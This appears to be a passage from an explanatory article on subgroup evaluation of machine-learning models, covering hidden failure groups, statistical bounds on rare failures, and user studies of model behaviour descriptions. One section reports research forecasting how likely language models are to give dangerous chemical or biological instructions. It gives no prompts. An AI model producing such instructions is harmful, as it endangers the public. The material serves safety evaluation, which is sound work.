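The researchers also used this approach on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. They scored the model by how well it ranked abnormal images above normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images with metal hardware, and 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease. The labels may explain part of the low score, because only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal.

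An expert can list only the kinds of case they think of. In error auditing, a person instead looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist discovered this way that one X-ray model depended on chest drains. On the same ranking scale, the model scored 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. But an auditor can easily overlook a rare kind of case, even one the model nearly always gets wrong.

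The third approach uses a program to cluster the images by the numbers the model computes just before its answer. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster, a difference that a person would probably have noticed. On MURA the clusters barely differed, with hardware in 29% of one and 26% of the other. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that newer discovery methods can expose such gaps in medical images.

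### Estimating attributes that nobody recorded

A hospital may know which kinds of case to check but not which images belong to them. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* therefore advises marking the relevant subsets in test sets and including the metadata needed to identify them, such as the patient's age or the scanner. Routine hospital images often lack this information. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPRA, a program that estimates the missing attributes from the image.

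CAPRA works in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts each attribute from the image, for example that the image quality is poor.
2. The program corrects the network's confidence, using a small set of images whose true attributes are known.
3. It compares the model's performance across the estimated groups. The attributes that count most are those that the network predicts reliably and across which performance differs most.

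The correction in the second step takes a weighted average of two probabilities. Suppose the network is 90% confident that an image is of poor quality, but only 70% of the images it labels "poor" actually are. If CAPRA weights the two equally, it uses 80%.

The researchers tested CAPRA on photographs of retinas, photographs of skin lesions, and chest X-rays. In each dataset, they checked how well CAPRA's groups matched the true groups for the attribute most closely tied to the model's failures. Another method, ExMap, clusters maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. CAPRA did much better than ExMap on retinas (83.3% agreement versus 37.4%) and skin lesions (81.7% versus 27.8%), but worse on chest X-rays (70.5% versus 84.2%).

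Training methods that used CAPRA's groups also had higher worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, on chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%.

CAPRA fills in a missing column of data about the images, but a person has to choose what the column records. It would not find the low-sun failure unless a tester had recorded the sun's height for some of the images. It also leaves very small groups out of its worst-group score. The researchers tested it on only one collection from outside the original datasets, a set of retinal photographs from handheld cameras.

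### When the test contains no failures

Some failures don't appear in the test at all. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent cases, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If no failures appear in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 2,000 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.15%, or one in 667. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in those 2,000 cases, yet it would occur about 100 times in a million uses. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.

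Testers should therefore report the upper bound instead of the zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports an upper bound of 13.9% for a check in which none of 20 components wrongly passed. The approximate rule gives 15%.

A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence when the failure is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares pairs of possible failure rates, using a test of 520 harmful requests. A model is about 14 times as likely to refuse all 520 if its failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely to do so at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so refusing every request hardly helps to distinguish the two lower rates.

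The bound is weaker when it has to cover several kinds of failure. If none of $M$ kinds has appeared in $n$ cases, a simple upper bound on the probability of the most common one is $\ln(M/0.05)/n$ (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*). With 100 kinds and 2,000 cases, the bound is 0.38%, compared with 0.15% for a single kind.

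Many rare kinds of failure can add up even if each one is below the bound. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, therefore bound the probability that the next case shows any kind of failure not seen before. Their method resembles a bet that this probability is below a chosen limit $u$. In a simple version, the bettor starts with one dollar and multiplies it after each case by

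$$1+\lambda(u-z)$$

where $z$ is 1 if the case shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. As long as the true probability is at least $u$, the bettor gains nothing on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the probability has fallen below $u$. With $u$ at 10% and $\lambda$ at 1, this takes 32 cases in a row without a new kind of failure. The tester can check the total after every case and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

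The researchers tried the full method on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure. It needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the probability of a new kind was below 10%. Only about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure, so that probability was never much above 20%. The number of sessions needed also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds, and here a language model and a clustering program divided them.

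### Finer groups leave fewer cases

If the tester gives low sun its own row, the detector's score of 20% is easy to see. The 95% interval is 10% to 35%, so 40 images are enough to reveal a failure this concentrated. A good result on 40 images would prove much less, because even with no errors the true error rate could still be 7%. When a tester divides $N$ cases into $K$ equal groups, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of $3K/N$ on the error rate of any group with no errors. For 10,000 images with no errors, the bound is 0.03% for the whole set and 3% for each of 100 groups.

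Dividing the data also doesn't add failures to it. If a failure affects 1 in 10,000 images, a tester with 10,000 images will see about one, whatever groups they use. To see more, they have to collect more images of the condition that causes it. Suppose the sun is directly behind a pedestrian in 1 in 5,000 images, and the model fails on half of those. Fifty new images of that condition would show about 25 failures.

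Small groups can also make it hard to treat every group equally well. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted how 4,591 Americans had answered a survey question about the effects of AI. For each person, their program gave a set of answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time. The set contained the true answer for 90.5% of people overall, but in an average trial the rates for the best and worst of 12 groups, defined by race and education, were 13.5 percentage points apart. Much of that difference was chance, since the groups' rates ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3% when averaged over 100 trials.

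Rafe and Das then set the program's cut-off separately for each group, which in theory guarantees at least 90% in all of them. The difference grew to 14.7 points because the smallest group's cut-off was based on only 32 people. The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, so a cut-off set from one small sample can be well off. Moving each group's cut-off towards the overall one reduced the difference to 13.3 points, about where it had started.

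### Errors with different costs

An average error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose that the 32 low-sun errors are all missed pedestrians, and that the detector's other 108 errors on dry days are false alarms that make the car brake briefly. Low sun then accounts for 23% of the errors. If a missed pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it accounts for 99.7% of the harm. A tester can include severity by weighting each error by its cost:

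$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_g P(g)\,e_g\,c_g$$

where $P(g)$ is the share of cases in group $g$, $e_g$ is the error rate there, and $c_g$ is the average cost of an error. The costs are a judgement, and people may disagree about them, but an unweighted average also makes a judgement, which is that all errors cost the same.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that serious disease is generally less common than mild disease. The X-ray model did worst on the patients who most needed it, those with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. Their condition can kill, whereas a collapsed lung with a drain is usually no longer dangerous. But the largest gap is not always the most harmful. The researchers consider the low score for degenerative joint disease on MURA unlikely to matter to patients.

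Groups can also differ in the kind of error a model makes. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined models that classify regions of breast X-rays as normal or abnormal. The models missed abnormalities more often when they appeared as architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the researchers adjusted for age, race and breast density. Breast density affected false alarms but had no significant effect on misses. A single error rate would combine misses, which can delay diagnosis, with false alarms, which can lead to unnecessary follow-up.

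### Checking every group at once

An imperfect model can't pass a test on every possible group, because it fails completely on the group made up of its own mistakes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, therefore study only groups with a fixed form, such as all combinations of recorded attributes. They start with an invented classifier that accepts every black man and white woman but rejects every black woman and white man. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that common methods for making models fair often leave substantial gaps of this kind in combined groups.

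Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a simple rule that predicts an outcome better than guessing, even though no simple rule predicts it perfectly. Suppose a classifier accepts 50% of people overall but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The rule "accepted if in the group, rejected otherwise" then correctly predicts 62% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than guessing picks out a group whose acceptance rate differs from the average.

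Computer scientists believe that no fast program can always solve this learning problem, even when the rules are simple combinations of yes/no attributes. If they are right, no fast program can check all such groups in every dataset. This is a worst-case result, and real datasets may be much easier. Kearns and colleagues found that simple regression worked well when searching for unfairly treated groups in data on crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes. Limiting groups to three conditions also keeps the number of combinations manageable. But a fast search of a rich family of groups can miss a weak group.

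The number of cases is less of an obstacle than the computing time. For each group, a tester can estimate the share of all cases that are in the group and that the model gets wrong. By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's, all $K$ estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with 95% probability if the number of cases is at least

$$n=\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A precision of two percentage points requires about 4,600 cases for one group. With 20 yes/no attributes, there are 9,920 groups defined by up to three conditions, and reaching the same precision for all of them at once requires about 16,100 cases, only 3.5 times as many. Because the guarantee covers every group, it also holds for one that a search picks out after seeing the data.

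However, the guarantee is weak for small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the data and require the product to stay below a limit, so a small group can have a large gap and still meet the requirement. They apply this to acceptance rates and false alarms, but the same would happen with the detector's accuracy.

| Group | Share of images | Performance gap (points) | Product (points) |
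|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 15% | 7.1 | 1.07 |
| Rainy night | 2% | 26.2 | 0.52 |
| Dry day, low sun | 0.4% | 76.2 | 0.30 |

With a limit of one point, only "night" fails, although the detector is far worse in the other two groups. With a lower limit, those groups would fail too, but checking it would require many more cases. The guarantee therefore rules out large problems in large groups of the chosen family but provides little assurance about rare conditions.

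Multicalibration is a related guarantee for models that output probabilities. It requires those probabilities to be about right in every group of the family. For example, among patients given a 10% chance of a disease, about 10% should have it, in each group as well as overall.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Companies that run language models face an extreme form of this problem because they test on thousands of requests and then answer billions. If a behaviour's probability is far below $1/n$, a test of $n$ requests will almost always show none of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a test can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

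A language model usually offers more information than whether it failed. It chooses each word at random according to probabilities that it computes, so a tester can often calculate how likely a harmful answer was even when the model refused. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this a request's elicitation probability. Their method takes the ten highest values in a small test and extrapolates to a larger number of requests. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the method assumes that for large $n$

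$$-\ln\left(-\ln Q(n)\right)=c\,\ln n+d$$

and fits $c$ and $d$ to the ten values. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The logarithm has then gone from −13.8 to −9.2, a reduction of a third. Two more reductions of a third give a probability of about 0.2% for one request in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

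Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

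With a factor-of-ten margin, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but that is still far more informative than a count of zero. Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

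The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people change their requests in response to the model's refusals, as an attacker would. They checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test, while going from thousands of requests to billions is an increase by a factor of about a million.

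*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) says that OpenAI's simulations of real use also lose precision once a behaviour is rare enough. Its method, RARETRAP, provokes a rare behaviour and then estimates how often ordinary requests would cause it. The researchers used it to study extreme resource consumption in 12 language models.

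### Conditions absent from the test data

If the detector's 10,000 images come from a city where it never snows, the test has no snow images to put in a group. Without any snow images, the rule of three gives no useful bound on the failure rate in snow. Clustering, searching and shrinkage don't help either, because they all start from images in the test set.

The other bounds have the same limitation, because they assume that the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on. A tester can correct for a known difference in proportions. If half of a delivery firm's driving is on rainy nights but only 2% of the test images are, each rainy-night image should count 25 times. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method in this way, as long as the tester knows the weights and no weight exceeds a fixed limit. The correction can't be made for snow if the test set has no snow images, because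 calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* also states that its upper limit is not guaranteed to hold for new kinds of component or changed conditions.

A tester can compare the test set with a list of the conditions the model will meet, and mark the missing ones as untested instead of assuming the overall score applies to them. Testing those conditions requires new data, for example from a winter of driving in a colder city. The list depends on what its author knows, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a new disease, or the marks a new treatment leaves on an X-ray, can make a hospital's list of case types obsolete at any time.

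## Whether operators decide better when given the account

An accurate account may not change what an operator does. To decide better with it, the operator has to notice that a case belongs to a described group, remember how the model performs on that group, and have a better option than following the model's output. Only tests with people can show whether this happens.

### Systems that report their own competence

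DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted machines to produce such accounts of themselves. Its web page *CAML* describes existing systems as unable to communicate how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions. The Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, now complete, aimed to help operators plan missions around the machines available and decide how much autonomy to give them.

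The defence company BAE Systems used a simulated self-driving car in its work on the programme. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles from a camera image. The company used a simulator to generate 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

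A topic model then learned the conditions that matter by treating each image as a mixture of conditions, just as topic models usually treat a document as a mixture of subjects. It also received the network's performance on each image and the network's "strategy", a set of similar activation patterns inside the network. Adding this information produced more useful conditions than using the images alone. Further models used the conditions to predict the network's performance and strategy.

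An operator could require, for example, that the network detect 99% of obstacles in time when it is sunny. If the system predicted that the network would not meet this requirement, it would suggest an alternative.

Planer and Sierchio report a fidelity score that reflects how often performance falls within the band expected for the conditions, rather than one that compares a rule's outputs with a model's. The score was 80% for a short summary that used only a few combinations of conditions, and 99% for the full set. A short summary has to give one band for cases that differ, just as the invented pedestrian detector's single score for "night" covers both dry and rainy nights. The full set avoids this, but a driver could hardly use it without a program to look up the current conditions.

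Both figures come from the developer's two-page paper, which reports no test with operators. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) describes similar work on an agent that plays a combat task in a video game. The researchers clustered the agent's games by measures such as how confident it was and how risky its situation was, but they also ran no user study.

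### Descriptions shown beside each case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested group accounts on 225 people recruited online. Each person labelled 30 items, either telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how the AI performs on a group of inputs.

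The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could set how often it was right. It gave the right answer on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak group, and one of five from another. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. When an item from a weak group came up, participants in the third condition also saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

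| Task | Weak groups | Gain from AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | Effect within the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points (6 to 22) | Not significant |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | Not significant | Not significant |
| Birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | About 8 points (0 to 16) | Significant for woodpeckers |

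People without AI were right on 56% of the reviews. Those with AI and descriptions were right on about 70%, still below the AI's own 73%. In the bird task, people with descriptions did better on average than either people or the AI alone. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. They could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and the AI was much less accurate than they were, so it could do little to improve their decisions.

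These gains are relative to people who had no AI. People with descriptions did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the AI's answers in any of the three tasks, though with about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Cabrera and colleagues identify two ways in which descriptions can help. First, people correct failures they have been warned about. With the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers trusted them and so did worse than people working alone. Adding the descriptions undid this damage. Second, people rely more on the AI where no description appears. The researchers had not expected this second effect, which they call the more consistent one, and they suggest that an AI seems more reliable once its errors belong to a few predictable groups. But on the ordinary items, too, the significant differences they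 report are between people with and without AI, so the evidence that the descriptions themselves increased reliance is weaker than they imply.

The review task shows how hard it is to act on a bare accuracy figure. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer on the ten items with a description would have been right on seven of them. Following the AI on the rest would have brought the total to 26 of 30 (87%). Participants scored far lower. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. In the picture tasks, the descriptions named the two classes the AI confused, which also indicated the likely right answer. That may be why the descriptions helped with woodpeckers, though they made no significant difference for wrens.

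People with descriptions also improved as they went along, by about 0.6 percentage points per review and 0.3 per bird. They did not differ significantly from people without descriptions in their ratings of how helpful the AI was, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it again. A company that surveyed its operators only about trust could therefore miss a change in how they use the system.

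The experiment made the operator's job easier than it would normally be. The description appeared beside the item it applied to, so nobody had to recognise the group or remember anything. A third of the items also came from weak groups, which leaves more room for improvement than most real work would. Suppose a person either follows the model or ignores it throughout each group. Compared with always following it, the most that a perfect account can add to overall accuracy is

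$$\sum_g P(g)\,\max(0,\;h_g-m_g)$$

where $P(g)$ is the group's share of cases, $h_g$ is the person's accuracy there without the model, and $m_g$ is the model's. If a driver alone would be right on 85% of rainy-night images and the detector is right on 70%, the account is worth 15 points on rainy nights but only 0.3 points overall. If the driver alone would be right on 65%, it adds nothing.

### Teaching the groups beforehand

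Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used real models and taught people the input groups before the test. They looked for groups where people misjudge when to rely on the model, which are not always the groups where the model is weakest. If people already ignore the model where it fails, teaching them about that failure doesn't improve their decisions.

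Their program, IntegrAI, needs records of how people answered on their own and when they chose to use the AI's answer. It places the cases in an embedding and searches for regions where a single instruction, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would reduce errors most compared with what people already do. A language model then describes each region using 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside.

To improve the description, the program finds the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst, then asks the language model to try again. One region contained night-time highways without cars. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description included "uncongested".

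In each lesson, a participant answers an example and learns whether they and the AI were right. The participant then sees the region's description, the instruction, and more examples from the region. At the end, participants repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested this on blurred road images, where people had to say whether there was a traffic light, and on multiple-choice exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the instruction beside each test case that fell in a region.

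| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with instructions | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, instructions only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a gain that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.042). People also answered faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Instructions without lessons seemed to lower accuracy by about five points, but the corrected p-value was 0.10, so this may be due to chance.

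It is less certain that the descriptions caused the gain on traffic lights. Another set of participants had shorter lessons based on Domino's groups, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance. Everyone who used the AI, including those without lessons, also first saw a card with its accuracy in several groups, such as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 90% on those with more than five. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to the card, and it can't show whether the card itself helped.

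Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the result on exam questions. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than the participants, so they seldom gained by ignoring it. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. These explanations often expressed uncertainty, which may have warned people well enough without lessons.

### Knowing that the model will fail

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of such lessons, because someone may learn that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it themselves. They repeated the exam-question study with the same questions and descriptions, but asked people only whether they would use the AI. Of 20 participants, 18 judged this better after the lessons, and the average improvement was large (p = 0.0009).

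Participants answered the same questions before and after the lessons, and the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had tried to recruit people online, but only two of the six people in a pilot gave answers that showed they understood the task. Lessons that work for doctoral students and their friends may not work for ordinary operators.

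Poor descriptions may also have contributed to the earlier null result. Stringham and colleagues tested whether several methods could recover known weaknesses, and had a language model rate the matches from 1 to 5. IntegrAI's descriptions averaged 3.25 at best, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored higher, averaging close to 4 for some models.

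Recent experiments with other kinds of help also found that people accept right answers more readily than they correct wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), AI support raised accuracy from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no type of support did significantly better than another. People who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 84.2% of the correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. For people who saw the AI's probability instead, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 low-confidence items. Seeing the model's two best answers helped people when the model was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong.

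These experiments concern help with single cases, so they are only indirect evidence about group accounts. They suggest that if the model is unreliable in a group, the account should include an action for operators to take, such as slowing down or asking a colleague, as well as a warning.

### What people remember

Someone who learns an account in advance has to recall it later. *Incremental XAI* tested this with a model that predicts house prices. The explanations gave a dollar amount for each attribute, such as $95,000 per thousand square feet of living area. For houses over 2,500 square feet, the incremental version kept those amounts and showed only what to add, such as another $120,000 per thousand square feet. Other participants saw a separate set of amounts for each group of houses, one set for all houses, or a new set for every house.

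For each of 30 houses, the 160 participants estimated the model's price before and after seeing an explanation. Before seeing it, people who had learned a single explanation for all houses were off by $270,000 on average, compared with $173,000 for the other participants. For large houses, people given either kind of group explanation also made more accurate first estimates than people given a new explanation for every house. So dividing the inputs into two groups helped people predict the model's prices.

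The incremental format mainly saved time. People took about 47 seconds per estimate with it and 56 seconds with separate sets. People who used the incremental format recalled the formula's fixed starting amount better than people who had seen one set or a new set each time, but not significantly better than those with separate sets. For most of the other amounts, recall did not differ significantly.

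The study covered two groups and one dividing line, and the researchers left decisions, such as whether to buy a house, to future work. Another 336 people, about two thirds of those who tried, failed the screening questions, which checked whether they could read and use the explanation. That count combines all four formats, and it suggests that many operators would struggle with explanations made of such amounts.

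### Unlisted, misapplied and outdated groups

An operator may assume that the model is reliable on a group the account leaves out. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, relying more on the AI for undescribed items helped, because the researchers had made the AI 95% accurate on them. In real use, nobody can set the AI's accuracy on the groups an account leaves out.

Suppose an account of the pedestrian detector warns only about rainy nights, and in other conditions a driver who used to check the road herself half the time now checks a fifth of the time. Of the 32 low-sun images that the detector gets wrong, she would have caught 16 before reading the account and would catch about six afterwards. The account is true, but it has made her less safe in low sun. No study described here measured this harm directly. *Engaging with AI* (2025) comes closest. It argues that showing people the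 AI's past performance probably led them to rely on it more even when it was wrong.

A better model may make a larger share of its errors outside any group worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues used 4,900 school mathematics problems to count the groups in which a model was wrong at least once in three attempts. Excluding one kind of problem with no right answers, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%. A user of GPT-4o would have less to memorise but would get no warning of most errors.

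A wrong description makes people cautious in the wrong cases, and many of the hypotheses that students formed from groups of photographs in the study by Johnson and colleagues were false. People can also misapply a correct description. After the lessons in the Stringham study, participants' ability to anticipate the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Where they got worse, they seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. A tester can check for this before releasing an account by giving people new cases and asking which group each belongs to.

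Even a correct account goes out of date when the developer updates the model. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners had fixed one problem only to see the model start failing in unrelated ways. Suppose an update to the pedestrian detector has these effects:

| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 98% | 99% |
| Rainy day | 95% | 90% |
| Dry night | 92% | 92% |
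| Rainy night | 70% | 95% |
| All images | 96.2% | 96.7% |

The detector's performance has improved both on average and on its worst group. But a driver who learned the old account will still be most careful on rainy nights, where the detector is now fairly good, and will trust it too much on rainy days. The problem is worse for drivers who know the old detector well, because they have more to unlearn. Cabrera and colleagues recommend issuing new descriptions with each new model. This requires repeating the per-group evaluation at every update and telling operators where performance has changed, since few will reread the whole table.

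### A warning for unfamiliar inputs

A program can check each input as it arrives and warn the operator if it resembles none of the conditions in the account. The region test in IntegrAI shows how this could work. Each region $k$ has a centre $c_k$ in the embedding, a radius $\gamma_k$, and a list of weights $w_k$ that set how much each number in the embedding counts. An input with embedding $e$ lies outside every region if

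$$\min_k\frac{\lVert w_k\circ(e-c_k)\rVert}{\gamma_k}\ge 1$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying the two lists number by number. (The original version also includes the AI's answer in the list.) IntegrAI gives no advice on such inputs and leaves people to their old habits. A warning system would alert the operator instead. It would need regions for every tested condition, including those where the model does well, or it would raise an alarm on most ordinary inputs.

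The tester sets the radii with held-out data, for example so that 99% of images from tested conditions fall inside some region. Most warnings can still be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows an unfamiliar condition, and the program flags 90% of those. In 100,000 images it will give 90 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about one warning in 12 is correct. People who see constant alerts begin to ignore them. Requiring several flagged images in a row before giving a warning would remove many of the false alarms, but it would also delay the correct ones.

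Distance also can't reveal failures inside a familiar region. The low-sun images may lie well within "dry day", and an embedding that doesn't encode the sun's height will not separate them from the other images there. The BAE system has a second check that might catch some of these cases. If the network normally uses one strategy in darkness but responds to a dark image with a strategy it otherwise uses only in sunshine, the system treats the response as probably inappropriate.

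*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that testers can't find every condition that needs a warning from test scores alone. The proof uses a feature that is always zero in the test data. One model ignores the feature and the other depends on it, yet both give identical outputs on every test case. Snow could be such a feature for two pedestrian detectors tested in a city where it never snows. The detectors would have the same score in every group, but one might fail in the first snowfall. To tell them apart beforehand, a tester would have to examine how each model computes its answers or collect images of snow.

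A monitor that checks inputs during use has an advantage here, because it can detect the snow when it arrives. Shakhovska and colleagues built one that works without being given the correct answers and lets the system decline to respond outside the conditions it can handle. They report that this cut errors by 28%. That figure is hard to judge without the share of cases declined, because a system that declines enough difficult cases will nearly always do better on the rest.

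The declined cases go to the operator, who may not be able to handle them either. Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to guide people who know they shouldn't use a model but can't do the task alone. A driver also needs the warning early enough to slow down and take over, such as at the first snowflakes rather than as a pedestrian steps off the kerb.
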